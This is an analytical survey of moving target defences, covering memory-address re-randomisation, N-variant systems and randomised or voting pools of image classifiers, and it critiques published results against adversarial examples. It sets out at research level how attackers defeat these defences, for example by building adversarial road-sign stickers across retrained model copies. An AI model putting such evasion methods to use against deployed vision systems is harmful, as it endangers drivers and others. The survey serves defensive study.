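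The attacker can avoid trying every possible mask. The shortest instructions are only one or two bytes long, and with some of them a right guess has a visible effect. For instance, one two-byte instruction jumps back to itself, so the server hangs if the guess is right and usually crashes if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore confirm the mask one piece at a time. If each piece is a single byte, finding the whole four-byte mask takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, and 514 on average.

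To find out what re-randomising does to this attack, Evans and colleagues divide the key into b fragments with s possible values each. The attacker finds the fragments in order and knows when each guess is right. An attack that succeeds after exactly L probes has split them among the b fragments, with at least one and at most s probes for each. The number of ways to do this is

N(L) = Σ (−1)^t × C(b, t) × C(L − ts − 1, b − 1), summed over t from 0 to b,

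where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n, and is zero if n is smaller than r. The terms with t above zero correct for splits that give some fragment more than s probes. Each of the s^b possible keys corresponds to exactly one split, so the probability of finishing after exactly L probes is

p(L) = N(L) / s^b.

The probability of finishing within m probes, P(m), is the sum of p(L) for all L up to m. For the four-byte mask it has a simple form as long as m is no more than 256:

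P(m) = C(m, 4) / 256^4.

C(m, 4) appears because the four right guesses can fall on any four of the m probes.

Now suppose the defender changes the key after every m probes, so that the attacker has to start again. The probability of success within j such periods is 1 − (1 − P(m))^j. Working this out for the intervals that Evans and colleagues consider gives:

| Key changes after | Chance of success before the change | Chance within 1,024 probes | Average probes needed |
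|---|---|---|---|
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 17 million | 17 billion |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 8,300 | 8.5 million |
| 50 probes | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 930 | 930,000 |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 110 | 110,000 |
| never | – | certain | 514 |

If the mask changes after every four probes, the attacker has to guess all four bytes correctly in a row. They would do better to guess the whole mask at once, which takes 4.3 billion attempts on average. Very fast changes therefore restore the 32 bits of security that the incremental attack removed, but add hardly anything beyond that.

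Evans and colleagues say that changing the addresses after every 50 or 100 probes is ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. This is a little harsh, since even a change every 100 probes increases the attacker's work about two hundredfold. But an attacker who sends 150 probes a second, as in the attack on Apache, would still succeed in about twelve minutes on average.

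The chance of success grows roughly with the fourth power of the interval between key changes, since the attacker must make four correct guesses within it. Allowing 100 probes per interval instead of 50 makes success seventeen times as likely. But the defender can't recognise probes and usually has to change the key at fixed time intervals. In an earlier experiment, members of the same group changed such masks every 100 milliseconds, which slowed programs by 14% on average. At 150 probes a second, the attacker can make about 15 per interval and needs three to four days on average to succeed. At ten times that rate, the attacker would need about 21 seconds.

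A defender can also change the key whenever a process crashes, since most wrong guesses cause a crash. Each crash then erases the attacker's progress, however fast they are. Evans and colleagues warn that a sophisticated attacker may find a probe that causes no crash, and they recommend changing the key both on a schedule and in response to events such as crashes.

Combining two defences may also help. If the attacker has to guess a 24-bit address before they can test one byte of the mask, the first step is a 32-bit search. This works only if the attacker cannot test the address and the mask separately, and only against attacks that need both. The attack on Apache injected no code, so a mask would not have hindered it.

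### Variants that need no secret

All these defences fail if the attacker learns the key. In *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006), the defender runs two or more variants in parallel and sends every input to all of them. A monitor compares their behaviour and stops them all if it differs. An attacker has to compromise every variant with the same input, and the defender builds the variants so that no input of a certain kind can do this.

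In the simplest version, one variant uses only addresses that begin with a 0 bit and the other only addresses that begin with a 1. Any complete address in an exploit is therefore missing from one of the variants. That variant crashes, and the monitor detects the crash before the other variant can send a reply or change a file. In the model's terms, no single attack covers both keys. Guessing and probing are pointless because even full knowledge of both variants doesn't help the attacker. One random bit would be almost worthless as a secret, but a one-bit difference between the variants is enough to stop the whole class of attacks that rely on a complete address.

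The argument depends on two properties. *Normal equivalence* means that the variants stay in matching states while inputs are normal. *Detection* means that any input that compromises one variant makes another do something the monitor can recognise. Cox and colleagues could not fully prove normal equivalence for a real server. They checked it whenever the variants made a request to the operating system, such as to read a file, and relied on informal arguments for what the variants did between requests.

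The protection covers only the property that differs between the variants. An attacker who needs only the distance between two items in memory finds the same distance in both variants. An attacker who can change the end of an existing address without changing its first bit may also produce an address that is valid in both. Circumvention and deputy attacks therefore remain possible. The defender can't simply put several differences into the same two variants, because the differences may interfere with one another. The method that Cox and colleagues describe requires n + 1 variants for n kinds of difference.

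Running everything twice also slows the server. The two-address version increased response times by 18% on a lightly loaded Apache server and nearly halved the amount of data served on a fully loaded one. When the monitor detects an attack, it stops the variants, so an attacker who can't break in may still be able to interrupt the service.

False alarms are a harder problem. Two copies of a program can behave differently for innocent reasons, such as handling simultaneous tasks in a different order. *Double Helix and RAVEN* (Co, Davidson and colleagues, 2016) describes a later attempt, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, to make a production-quality version. After eight months, the system could handle only programs that do one thing at a time. One of the group's own tools for creating variants set off the monitor because it caused the variants to make different requests to the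 operating system. Another alarm, on an ordinary input, seemed to come from a mistake in the variants, but the cause was a previously unknown bug in the program.

Cox and colleagues could guarantee detection because they knew exactly how their variants differed. They contrast this with an older method, N-version programming, in which teams independently write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Experiments found that the teams' programs sometimes shared flaws, and an input that exploits a shared flaw can compromise every version without causing any disagreement.

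## Cars that retrain their own vision models

Car makers usually train one vision model and install a copy in every car, where it stays unchanged until the next software update. An attacker can buy a car, read the model out of its memory, and take as long as they like to design stickers that make it misread a road sign. The same stickers should then work on every car with that model. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposed that each car should train its own set of models after it leaves the factory. The defence was first called fMTD (f for "fork") and later DeepMTD.

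They had in mind a real attack by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, which had shown that small stickers on the road could make Tesla's Autopilot steer towards the opposite lane.

### From one factory model to twenty

The maker supplies each car with a factory model, also called the base model, and a set of training pictures. The car then does the following:

1. It copies the base model and adds random noise to every parameter. A neural network stores its parameters in large tables, and the noise for each table lies between w times its smallest entry and w times its largest. If the entries run from −0.5 to 0.5 and w is 0.2, no parameter moves by more than 0.1.
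2. It trains the altered copy on the stored pictures until accuracy on a separate set of pictures has failed to improve for five passes through the data, and keeps the version from the best pass.
3. It repeats this until it has 20 retrained copies, each with its own noise.
4. On the road, all 20 copies classify each sign, and the car takes the most common label as the answer. If the copies disagree, the car treats the picture as a possible attack.

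By default, a single copy with a different output triggers the alarm, though the maker can set a looser threshold. In autonomous mode, the car follows the vote whether or not there is an alarm. In the other mode, the car prompts the driver to identify the sign when there is an alarm.

Retraining 20 road-sign models took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for vehicles and robots. An electric car could do this while it charges overnight. A copy retrained from the base model needs only 12 or 13 passes through the road-sign pictures, while a model trained from scratch needs 22. If the time is proportional to the number of passes, training 20 models from scratch would take about 80 minutes. Starting from the base model therefore saves only about half an hour a night, though it saves more for some other tasks, and the retrained copies give weaker protection than models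 trained from scratch.

Running 20 models on every picture also takes time. Song and colleagues therefore had the car start with three models and add more, one at a time, only if those disagreed. At the strictest setting, the car used an average of 4.1 models for an ordinary road sign and 13.4 for an adversarial one.

### What the attacker still knows

Song and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete base model, perhaps from a car's memory or a disgruntled employee, and all the training pictures. The attacker also knows how the car adds noise and retrains, including the probability distribution of the random numbers, and can train any number of models. The attacker lacks only the random numbers that a particular car drew and the parameters that its retraining produced.

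The defence therefore follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with the random draws as the key. The threat model leaves out attackers who can copy the 20 models from the victim's car, on the grounds that anyone with that much access has more direct ways to cause a crash. Buying a second car of the same type would not help an attacker much, because its models come from different draws and the attacker could make similar ones without it.

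Song and colleagues write that, by the strict standards of information security, an attacker who has the base model and knows the retraining procedure already has some information about every retrained copy. They conclude that the copies are only a "quasi-secret", and add that a moving target defence is "not meant for perfect security" but for making attacks much harder. The word "quasi-secret" also appears in the abstract of their preprint. The 2021 version drops the word but keeps the concession about perfect security.

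This concession is important because the attacker cannot guess the car's random draws but may not need to. One sticker may work for many possible draws or, in the terms Evans and colleagues used for memory addresses, cover many keys.

### One stolen model against a new one

To measure how often attacks carry over from one model to another, Song and colleagues used three collections of small pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and 43 kinds of German road signs (GTSRB). For each collection, they trained a base model and built adversarial examples with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes a model give the wrong label. Every example fooled the base model. They then trained a new model from scratch, with the same architecture, and tried the same examples on it. The new model gave a wrong label for 6.72% of the digits, 17.3% of the photographs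 and 7.17% of the road signs.

These rates are low, and the CIFAR-10 figure may overstate the transfer. Song and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker, but their base model mislabelled about 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Some of the 17.3% may be mistakes the new model would have made without an attack.

The choice of attack, on the other hand, favours the defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting, κ, for how confidently the model must give the wrong label. Song and colleagues set it to zero so that people would not notice the changes. The attack then stops as soon as the base model gives the wrong label, and a model with a slightly different boundary between the two classes may still classify the image correctly. When they allowed larger changes on CIFAR-10, more examples transferred. Someone who puts stickers on a real road sign can probably accept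 visible changes, since drivers are used to seeing stickers and dirt on signs.

The next experiment tested 20 new models at once, again trained from scratch. For each collection, Song and colleagues built 570 adversarial examples on the base model and counted how many different labels the 20 models gave each example. The models disagreed on 51% of the examples, so checking for disagreement would have caught about half of the attacks. They all agreed on the other 49%, and their answer was correct in 99.5% of those cases. A misled model also tended to give a different wrong label from the one the attacker wanted, which splits the wrong votes and helps the correct label get the most votes.

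### Twenty votes

Voting works extremely well if the models make their mistakes independently. Take the worst of the three error rates, 17.3%. The probability that exactly k of 20 models are wrong is C(20, k) × 0.173^k × 0.827^(20−k), where C(20, k) again counts the possible choices of k models. A wrong majority needs at least 11 wrong votes, so its probability is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.173^k × 0.827^(20−k), summed over k from 11 to 20, ≈ 0.00015.

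That is 1.5 in 10,000, over a thousand times lower than a single model's error rate. The real figure would be even lower if the wrong votes split among several labels.

The calculation fails if some pictures are hard for all the models. Suppose one adversarial example in ten is so good that it fools each model with probability 90%, while the rest fool each model with probability 9.2%. The average error rate is again 17.3%:

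0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.092 ≈ 0.173.

But the good examples nearly always fool most of the models, so the majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. Testing a single model would not distinguish this case from the previous one, even though the vote fails almost 700 times as often here.

The experiment with 20 new models shows some clustering of this kind. If the models had made errors independently at the measured rates, all 20 would have been correct on about 17% of the examples, averaged over the three collections. Instead, all 20 were correct on almost half. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments may have used different mixes of examples, but it suggests that most of the errors fell on a limited number of pictures.

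Those models at least started from different random parameters. A car's retrained copies have more in common because they also start close to the same parent model, and training may move them back towards it. A single retrained copy classified about 80% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. If the copies erred independently, a majority vote of 20 would be right more than 99% of the time. In the experiment, the vote's accuracy stayed below 90%, which Song and colleagues attribute to the high correlation between the copies' outputs.

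Designers of N-variant systems can rule out these shared failures for a given kind of attack, but random noise gives no such guarantee.

### How often the cars were right

Song and colleagues then tested the complete defence, with 20 retrained copies, against attacks built on the base model. The copies correctly labelled 98% of the adversarial examples by voting alone on CIFAR-10 (with w at 0.3) and on road signs (with w at 0.5). They did worse on handwritten digits, where the attack had made larger changes to the images. When the researchers replaced the retrained copies with models trained from scratch, accuracy on the digits rose to nearly 100%.

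The published version adds a fourth collection to the preprint's three, with pictures of hand shapes from American Sign Language. In this test, which ran on a smaller computer, the copies outvoted the attack in only 81.3% of cases, well below the 98% figure, so almost one attack in five succeeded. The researchers added this task after they had designed the method.

With a person's help, the defence rate rose to 100% for sign language and came close to 100% for road signs, but 4% of ordinary road signs set off false alarms. Song and colleagues assume that the person never makes a mistake. However, a driver who is asked about one in every 25 harmless signs, at speed, may stop paying attention. On CIFAR-10, the strictest setting raised a false alarm for more than 20% of ordinary photographs.

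### An attacker who retrains their own copies

All of these attacks used only the base model, although under the threat model the attacker also has the training data and procedure. An adaptive attacker would use them to retrain a set of copies and look for a change that fools the whole set. The 2019 paper left attacks on the defence itself to future work, and Song, Yan and Tan carried out this retraining attack in *DeepMTD* (2021).

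Their attacker retrained 20 copies and added up the 20 loss functions, so that each step of the attack pushed all the copies towards the wrong label together. The researchers first tried the results on the attacker's own copies, then on a further model that the attack had not used. Finally, they tried 100 examples from each collection on a car's 20 copies, with w at 0.3. They report the share of attacks that raised no alarm and the share of those that still got the right label, and from these one can work out how often all 20 copies gave the same wrong label:

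| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the base model, tried on a new model | 6.72% | 17.3% | 7.17% |
| Attack on 20 copies, tried on the same copies | 50% | 57% | 52% |
| Attack on 20 copies, tried on a further model | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Attack on 20 copies, all 20 of the car's copies agree on a wrong label | 2 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 5 in 100 |

For road signs, the attack's success rate on a model whose parameters the attacker didn't know rose from 7% to 51%, almost as high as on the copies the attacker had studied.

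The last row shows that the copies' errors are far from independent. If each of the car's 20 copies had a 51% chance of misreading a given sign, independently of the others, all 20 would be wrong about once in 700,000 attempts. In the experiment, all 20 were wrong five times in 100. In those cases the copies agreed with each other, so the car would have accepted the wrong label without asking the driver.

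The share of attacks the defence stops depends on how many false alarms the driver will tolerate. At about 2% false alarms, it stopped 98.9% of the road-sign attacks built on the base model but only 72% of those built on 20 copies, so the attacker's success rate rose from about one in 90 to more than one in four. For the stronger attack, the attacker also needed the training data and some extra computing. If the car's own computer can retrain 20 copies in 45 minutes, an attacker presumably can too.

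A determined attacker could probably do better than this. In the examples that *DeepMTD* prints, only a narrow majority of the attacker's copies, between 55% and 65%, gave the wrong label. Larger changes would probably have made more copies do so. The attacker could also retrain a second set of copies, test each sticker on it, and discard the ones that fail. The experiment did not filter its 100 examples this way.

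This matters more on a public road than in the laboratory, because thousands of cars may pass the same sign. Giving each car its own models was meant to stop one sticker from fooling every car. If 5% of stickers fool whole sets of copies for reasons the sets share, an attacker who finds one of these stickers may still fool much of the traffic. The experiments did not measure this directly, because they counted successes over many pictures rather than many cars.

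Song and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that needs only the training data. It uses a *universal* perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that an attacker can add to many different pictures. The pattern fooled the road-sign model they built it on only 38% of the time, but it worked almost as well on a new model, at 37%. DeepMTD stopped 84% of these attacks with 5% false alarms, and 95% with 11% false alarms.

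Training the models from scratch is a good defence against the attack on 20 copies. The 20 models then disagreed on all of the attacker's examples in all three collections. For road signs, the defence rate was 99% at 4% false alarms. However, the attacker in this test had prepared with retrained copies of the base model, and an attacker who knew that the car trained its models from scratch would prepare with models trained the same way. Song and colleagues prefer retraining because real factory models are larger than the ones they tested, may need more data and time than a car has, and contain expert tuning that a new model would lose. Retraining is practical because it starts from a well-made base model, but that base model is also what helps the attacker most.

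### A new set for every frame

Overnight retraining also has practical drawbacks. A petrol car would have to run it from the battery, and every car has to store the training data. *Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the retraining with a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into the parameters of a finished classifier. The generator makes a road-sign model in about 0.1 milliseconds on the same computer as before, so the car can use a new set of models for every camera frame.

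The researchers trained the generator to produce varied models, and alongside it a second network that tried to fool them. They then tested the system against an attacker who has the training data and has built a surrogate model. With about 2% false alarms, the results for road signs were:

| Attack | Success on the attacker's surrogate | Success against Sardino |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 2.5% |
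| Fast gradient sign (a single gradient step) | 97.4% | 3.7% |
| Universal perturbation | 45% | 8.5% |
| Patch | 33.1% | 11.8% |

The attacks that worked best on the surrogate, by tailoring the change to one picture and one model, did worst against Sardino. A patch, which is a visible shape that works on many pictures, fooled the surrogate only a third of the time but got past Sardino more often than any other attack. It is also the easiest to print and stick on a sign.

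The generator never changes, so it gives attackers something new to steal. Song and colleagues tested an attacker who had the generator and used it to make a surrogate set of models. The defence still did much better against this attacker than against one who had copied the exact models in use. The latter succeeded 52% of the time at a false alarm rate of 1.1%, and 37% of the time at 5.2%.

Changing the models with every frame is meant to counter this kind of theft by making a stolen set out of date almost at once. It does less against an attacker who uses surrogate models and never looks at the car's own because, as with memory layouts, changing the models more often does not widen the range of possible models. Song and colleagues partly recognise this. They suggest that a new set every night may be enough against an outsider with limited access, and recommend a new set for every frame if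 an insider can often get at the models.

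## Pools of models that are switched or replaced

A company that classifies pictures on its own servers can keep a pool of trained models and vary which one it uses, so an attacker doesn't know which model will process a given picture. Usually only one model classifies each picture, whereas Song and colleagues' cars classify every picture by a vote among models. The company can also replace the whole pool at intervals.

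### A game with two models

A small game with invented numbers shows when switching helps. A company has two models, and an attacker has two ways of altering pictures. The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack fools each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 20% |
| Attack B | 20% | 90% |

If the company always uses model 1 and the attacker knows it, attack A works 90% of the time. If the company instead flips a fair coin for every picture to choose between the two models and hides the result, attacks A and B each succeed in ½ × 90% + ½ × 20% = 55% of cases. The attacker may know both models and the odds. The only secret is the result of the flip, which is a one-bit key.

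A biased coin would protect the company less than a fair one. If the company uses model 1 with probability p, attack A succeeds in 20 + 70p per cent of cases and attack B in 90 − 70p per cent. The attacker picks the attack with the higher success rate, and that rate is lowest when p is one half.

Then the attacker finds attack C, which fools both models in 80% of cases, so it no longer matters which model the coin selects. Switching now lowers the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points instead of 35.

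Adding models does not get round this. Suppose the pool has n equally likely models, and an attack fools the model it was built for in 90% of cases and each of the others in t per cent. Its overall success rate is

(90 + (n − 1) × t) / n per cent.

With t at 20, ten models reduce the attacker's success rate to 27%, and no number of models reduces it below 20%. With t at 80, ten models reduce it only to 81%. The secret is about 3.3 bits in both cases, but it protects far better in the first.

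The game also allows only one attempt per picture. If a picture fools model 1 but not model 2, and an attacker can submit it five times, there is a 97% chance that the coin will select model 1 at least once and the picture will get through.

### MTDeep: choosing the odds

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies this game to real networks. The defender measures e(n,u), the percentage of test pictures on which attack u fools network n, and then gives each network a probability x(n) of answering. Sengupta and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the networks and will eventually work out these probabilities by watching the system. The defender therefore has to choose probabilities that work well even against the attacker's best response. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds.

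The defender also has ordinary users to serve. If a share α of the pictures comes from attackers, and network n labels a(n) per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, the defender chooses the probabilities that maximise

α × min over u of Σ x(n) × (100 − e(n,u)) + (1 − α) × Σ x(n) × a(n), with both sums over n.

When there are no attackers, the defender does best by using the most accurate network for every query. The more attackers there are, the more the defender gains by spreading queries across the networks.

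For handwritten digits, Sengupta and colleagues trained three networks of different types: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). They built a fast gradient sign attack on each. If every picture is an attack, the best odds are 27.4% for the CNN, 6.1% for the MLP and 66.5% for the HRNN. The last column below applies these odds to the measured success rates:

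| Attack built on | Fools CNN | Fools MLP | Fools HRNN | Fools the random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88% | 64% | 64% | 71% |
| MLP | 52% | 98% | 76% | 71% |
| HRNN | 25% | 62% | 90% | 71% |

All three attacks succeed equally often against the mix, so knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker choose between them. The attack designed for the CNN, the best single network, would fool it 88% of the time. Switching between networks at these odds lowers the attacker's success rate by 17 percentage points, while equal odds would have lowered it by about 13.

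That is a modest gain for three networks with such different structures. An attack built on the CNN still fools each of the others almost two times in three. Sengupta and colleagues call the property they need *differential immunity*. For each attack, they take the gap between its highest and lowest success rates across the networks, add one, and divide by the highest rate plus one. The pool's score is the lowest of these values, and a score near 1 means that every attack rarely fools at least one network. The digit networks scored (88.37 − 63.63 + 1) / (88.37 + 1) ≈ 0.29.

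An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used six well-known networks and a universal perturbation for each. The best single network labelled 22% of the attacked photographs correctly. The mix of networks labelled 42% correctly, so the attack still succeeded more often than not.

Random switching can make things worse. In a third test, the digit networks had gone through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training pictures. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the CNN on 20% of pictures, the MLP on 10% and the HRNN on 40%. If the company chose among the three with equal probability, the attack would succeed 23% of the time, so it would have done better to use the CNN openly every time. Sengupta and colleagues report about 24% for MTDeep itself, which is hard to reconcile with their own measurements. Those measurements imply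 that using the CNN about 60% of the time and the MLP for the rest would limit every attack to a success rate of at most 16%. However, they tried the Carlini–Wagner attack on only 20 pictures, so the MLP's 10% means two pictures.

The optimal odds protect only against the attacks that the defender has measured, and each of these targets a single network. The table has no attack C that targets them all, but an attacker who knows all the networks could try to build one by adding up their loss functions, as Song and colleagues later did with 20 retrained copies.

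### Morphence: a new pool every thousand queries

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, were more concerned with an attacker who sends query after query to the same model until something works, and can then repeat the successful attack for ever. Their system replaces the whole pool before the attacker has had much time with it. It makes each pool as follows:

1. It copies a base model ten times and adds random noise to every parameter of every copy.
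2. It retrains each copy on its own version of the training pictures, shifted or rotated by random amounts. If a copy does not recover nearly all of the base model's accuracy, the system starts it again with less noise.
3. It puts some of the copies through adversarial training: five of the ten for handwritten digits, and eight or nine of the ten for the photographs in CIFAR-10.

All ten copies process each query, and the system returns the answer with the highest confidence. Models hardened by adversarial training usually do worse on ordinary pictures. Amich and Eshete hoped that the answers returned would come mostly from unhardened copies for ordinary pictures and from hardened copies for attacks. After 1,000 queries, the system switches to the next pool, prepared in advance.

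A year later, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, added a detector and tested both versions. This table combines the CIFAR-10 results from the two papers, with nine hardened copies in each pool. It gives the percentage of pictures that each system labelled correctly:

| Attack | Fixed model | Fixed hardened model | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
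| Fast gradient sign | 20.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 46.8 |
| Projected gradient descent | 10.1 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 52.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3 | 1.3 | 40.9 | 44.7 |
| SPSA | 39.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Surrogate, fast gradient sign | 17.0 | 39.3 | 40.8 | – |
| Surrogate, Carlini–Wagner | 51.4 | 54.7 | 55.0 | – |

SPSA estimates the gradient without access to any parameters, using the answers to many slightly different queries. In the last two rows, the attacker trains a surrogate on the system's answers and attacks the surrogate.

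Morphence loses about one point of accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with eight for the fixed hardened model. On handwritten digits, it also did better than the hardened model against every attack, often by a wide margin.

The jump from 1.3% to 40.9% against Carlini–Wagner is weak evidence for the defence. Amich and Eshete call this attacker white-box, but gave them only the base model and not the pool. The fixed models seem to have faced an attacker with their exact parameters, since Carlini–Wagner examples rarely transfer between models, yet these fooled the hardened model nearly every time. So the comparison is largely between an attacker who has the target model and one who has only the base model it was made from. When the attacker has to train a surrogate in both cases, Morphence's lead over the hardened model shrinks to between 0.3 and 3.4 points, depending on the attack and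 on whether eight or nine of the copies are hardened.

Projected gradient descent exposed a worse problem in the first Morphence, which classified only about 10% of the attacked photographs correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. Nine of its ten copies had adversarial training, but it relied on the one without it for nearly every attacked photograph. Strong attacks tend to make a vulnerable model very confident in its wrong answer, so a rule that selects the most confident model tends to select one the attack has fooled.

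Morphence-2.0 therefore uses a detector to measure how far each picture lies from the training data, and sends unusual pictures to the hardened copies. In the version shown in the table, a picture counts as unusual if it scores higher than 90% of a sample of ordinary pictures. Accuracy against projected gradient descent rises to 52%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by about three points. But the four attacks that Amich and colleagues used are not designed to fool the detector. An adaptive attacker would add the detector's score to the loss function and look for changes that keep the picture close to the training data.

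### What a new pool changes

Amich and Eshete also measured the effect of replacement alone. They attacked the first pool with SPSA, kept the pictures that fooled it, and submitted them to the next four pools. On handwritten digits, 87% of the pictures no longer fooled the models. On CIFAR-10 photographs, only 21% stopped working, so an attacker could still use about 79% of them after the change.

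The pools are alike because they are made from one base model. Amich and Eshete also made four copies without adversarial training. When they retrained all four on the same photographs, 95% of the fast gradient sign examples that fooled one CIFAR-10 copy also fooled another. Shifting and rotating each copy's training photographs lowered this to 86%, and for SPSA the rate fell from 84% to 78%. The 78% is close to the 79% that still worked after a change of pool, so a new pool seems to differ from the old one about as much as two copies in the same pool differ from each other.

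Amich and Eshete correctly argue that an attacker who knows the whole method still could not reproduce the exact pool. But the attacker can make other pools by the same procedure and keep only the pictures that fool most of them, as they could with the cars' retrained copies.

Replacing the pool helps more against an attacker who works only through queries, because it interrupts the search. How much progress the attacker loses depends again on how similar the pools are. An attacker who has found three of the four bytes of a memory mask loses all of that progress when the mask changes. But a photograph that nearly fools one pool is probably a good starting point for attacking the next. Even against blind guesses at a memory address, constant re-randomisation only doubled the attacker's work.

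Morphence doesn't change between pool replacements. The picture alone determines which model is most confident, so the same picture gets the same answer until the pool expires. An attack that needs fewer than a thousand queries can therefore finish against what is effectively one fixed model.

A company also can't replace pools as often as it likes. Amich and Eshete require that K × Q × T > P, where K is the number of finished pools in stock, Q the number of queries that each pool answers, T the time that one query takes, and P the time needed to make another pool. A large stock allows a small Q for a while, but in the long run the company can't use up pools faster than it makes them. For example, if a pool took an hour to train and the service answered ten queries a second, each pool would have to last for 36,000 queries on average. In the experiment, the researchers made five pools beforehand,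 just enough for their 5,000 test queries.

Replacing the pool most hinders an attacker who has stolen the current one, as with the cars that drew new models for every frame.

### A vote by four models out of ten

*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) combines switching with voting. For each task, it trains ten models of various designs. For every input, it draws four of the ten at random and returns their most common answer, breaking ties at random. There are 210 possible draws, which gives 7.7 bits of entropy.

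The attacker in their tests knows all ten models but builds each example to fool only four of them. Suppose the attack makes those four all give the same wrong label and has no effect on the other six. Of the 210 possible draws of four models, 25 contain at least three fooled models and 90 contain exactly two, which produces a tie. If half of those ties are decided in the attacker's favor, the attack succeeds in (25 + 45) / 210 of the draws, or one in three. A single model drawn at random would be fooled 40% of the time. But an attack that fools all ten models succeeds on every draw.

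The test results range between these extremes. On network traffic records, the system kept 99.8% accuracy against examples built on the attacker's own surrogate models. Drawing a single model gave 43.1%, and a fixed model gave 19.6%. The results on handwritten digits are less informative because some of the attacks were too weak to test the defence. For example, the fast gradient sign attack left even the fixed model 98.2% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the system.

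The defence did very little for models that classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Under the fast gradient sign attack, the system's accuracy fell from 66% to 22%, compared with 20% for the fixed model and about 33% for guessing. Tahayori and colleagues explain that examples made for particular models often reduced the accuracy of most models in the pool. They left attacks that target more than four models to future work, although an attacker who has all ten models has little reason to target only four.

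### Attacks on the whole pool

In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) tested an attacker who can work on the entire pool. They used a game of up to 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. In each round, the defender picks a model at random, and the attacker receives the gradient of that model's loss. The attacker then takes one step of projected gradient descent, keeping the total change to each pixel within 8 out of 255. The attacker wins as soon as a model the defender picks mislabels the image.

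The pools held one to three networks of different designs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG11), some with ordinary training and some hardened. These are average results from 100 games each:

| Pool | Rounds until the attacker won |
|---|---|
| One ordinary ResNet-18 | 2.3 |
| Three ordinary networks of different designs | 4.6 |
| An ordinary and a hardened ResNet-18 | 5.7 |
| One hardened ResNet-18 | 8.4 |
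| Three hardened networks of different designs | 9.7 |

Adversarial training delayed the attacker much more than switching did. The two extra hardened networks in the last row added little more than one round, and some of that could be noise, since the confidence intervals overlap. Adding an ordinary network to a hardened one made the pool weaker because the attacker only has to wait until the ordinary network answers, as with repeated attempts in the coin game.

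Ahmed and colleagues write in their introduction that in general "the attacker always wins", but report in their results that the attacker beat the hardened networks "most of the time". Their averages count only the games that the attacker won, so they show how long a pool lasted when it lost, not how often it held out. This attacker is also unusually well informed. Ahmed and colleagues consider white-box attacks mostly impractical against commercial systems, whose models sit behind other layers of security.

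They attribute the result to the networks' gradients pointing in similar directions. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. To a first approximation, a step along model 1's gradient raises model 2's loss by a fraction of what the best step of the same length would, and that fraction equals the cosine. The attacker therefore loses almost nothing by not knowing which model comes next if the cosine is 0.9, but if it is 0, the step doesn't raise model 2's loss.

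For ResNet-18 and VGG11, Ahmed and colleagues found similarities between 0.83 and 0.97. These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from a single picture. Ahmed and colleagues also seem to have compared the total change to the picture, not just the latest step. After several rounds, the changes proposed by the two networks share all the earlier steps, so they would look alike even if the gradients did not. The explanation is plausible and fits the high transfer rates between Morphence's copies, but this measurement does not establish it.

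Martin, Fan and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about their own system in *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI*. They trained an ensemble of models meant to be diverse, shifted or distorted each input at random, and randomised the output. The defence was ineffective against a white-box attacker, who could bypass the random outputs completely by attacking a surrogate without randomness. Attackers can also average over random choices. The researchers found that their models lacked the diversity the method needs. They also tested the defence against a black-box attacker with an ensemble of surrogates, and concluded that success against such attackers depends crucially on attacks transferring poorly between models.

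### Training models to differ

The models in a pool can be made less similar by training them differently. Using different data is not enough. Sengupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on separate sets of pictures were still fooled by attacks designed for the other networks. Morphence's results suggest that the type of training matters more. In a pool of four copies, attacks transferred least when two or three copies had adversarial training, and transferred more when all four did, because the copies then had more in common.

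In *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) make low transfer a goal of training. They train a set of models that do the same job but are "adversarially disjoint", so that an attack on one should rarely work on another. The owner hands the models out individually and at random, like the cars' per-device models, and an attacker who obtains one should learn little about the rest. On CIFAR-10, against a wide range of attacks, they report significantly lower transfer than with an existing method for making ensembles diverse. They also report higher average accuracy under attack than a set of models with adversarial training, and no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

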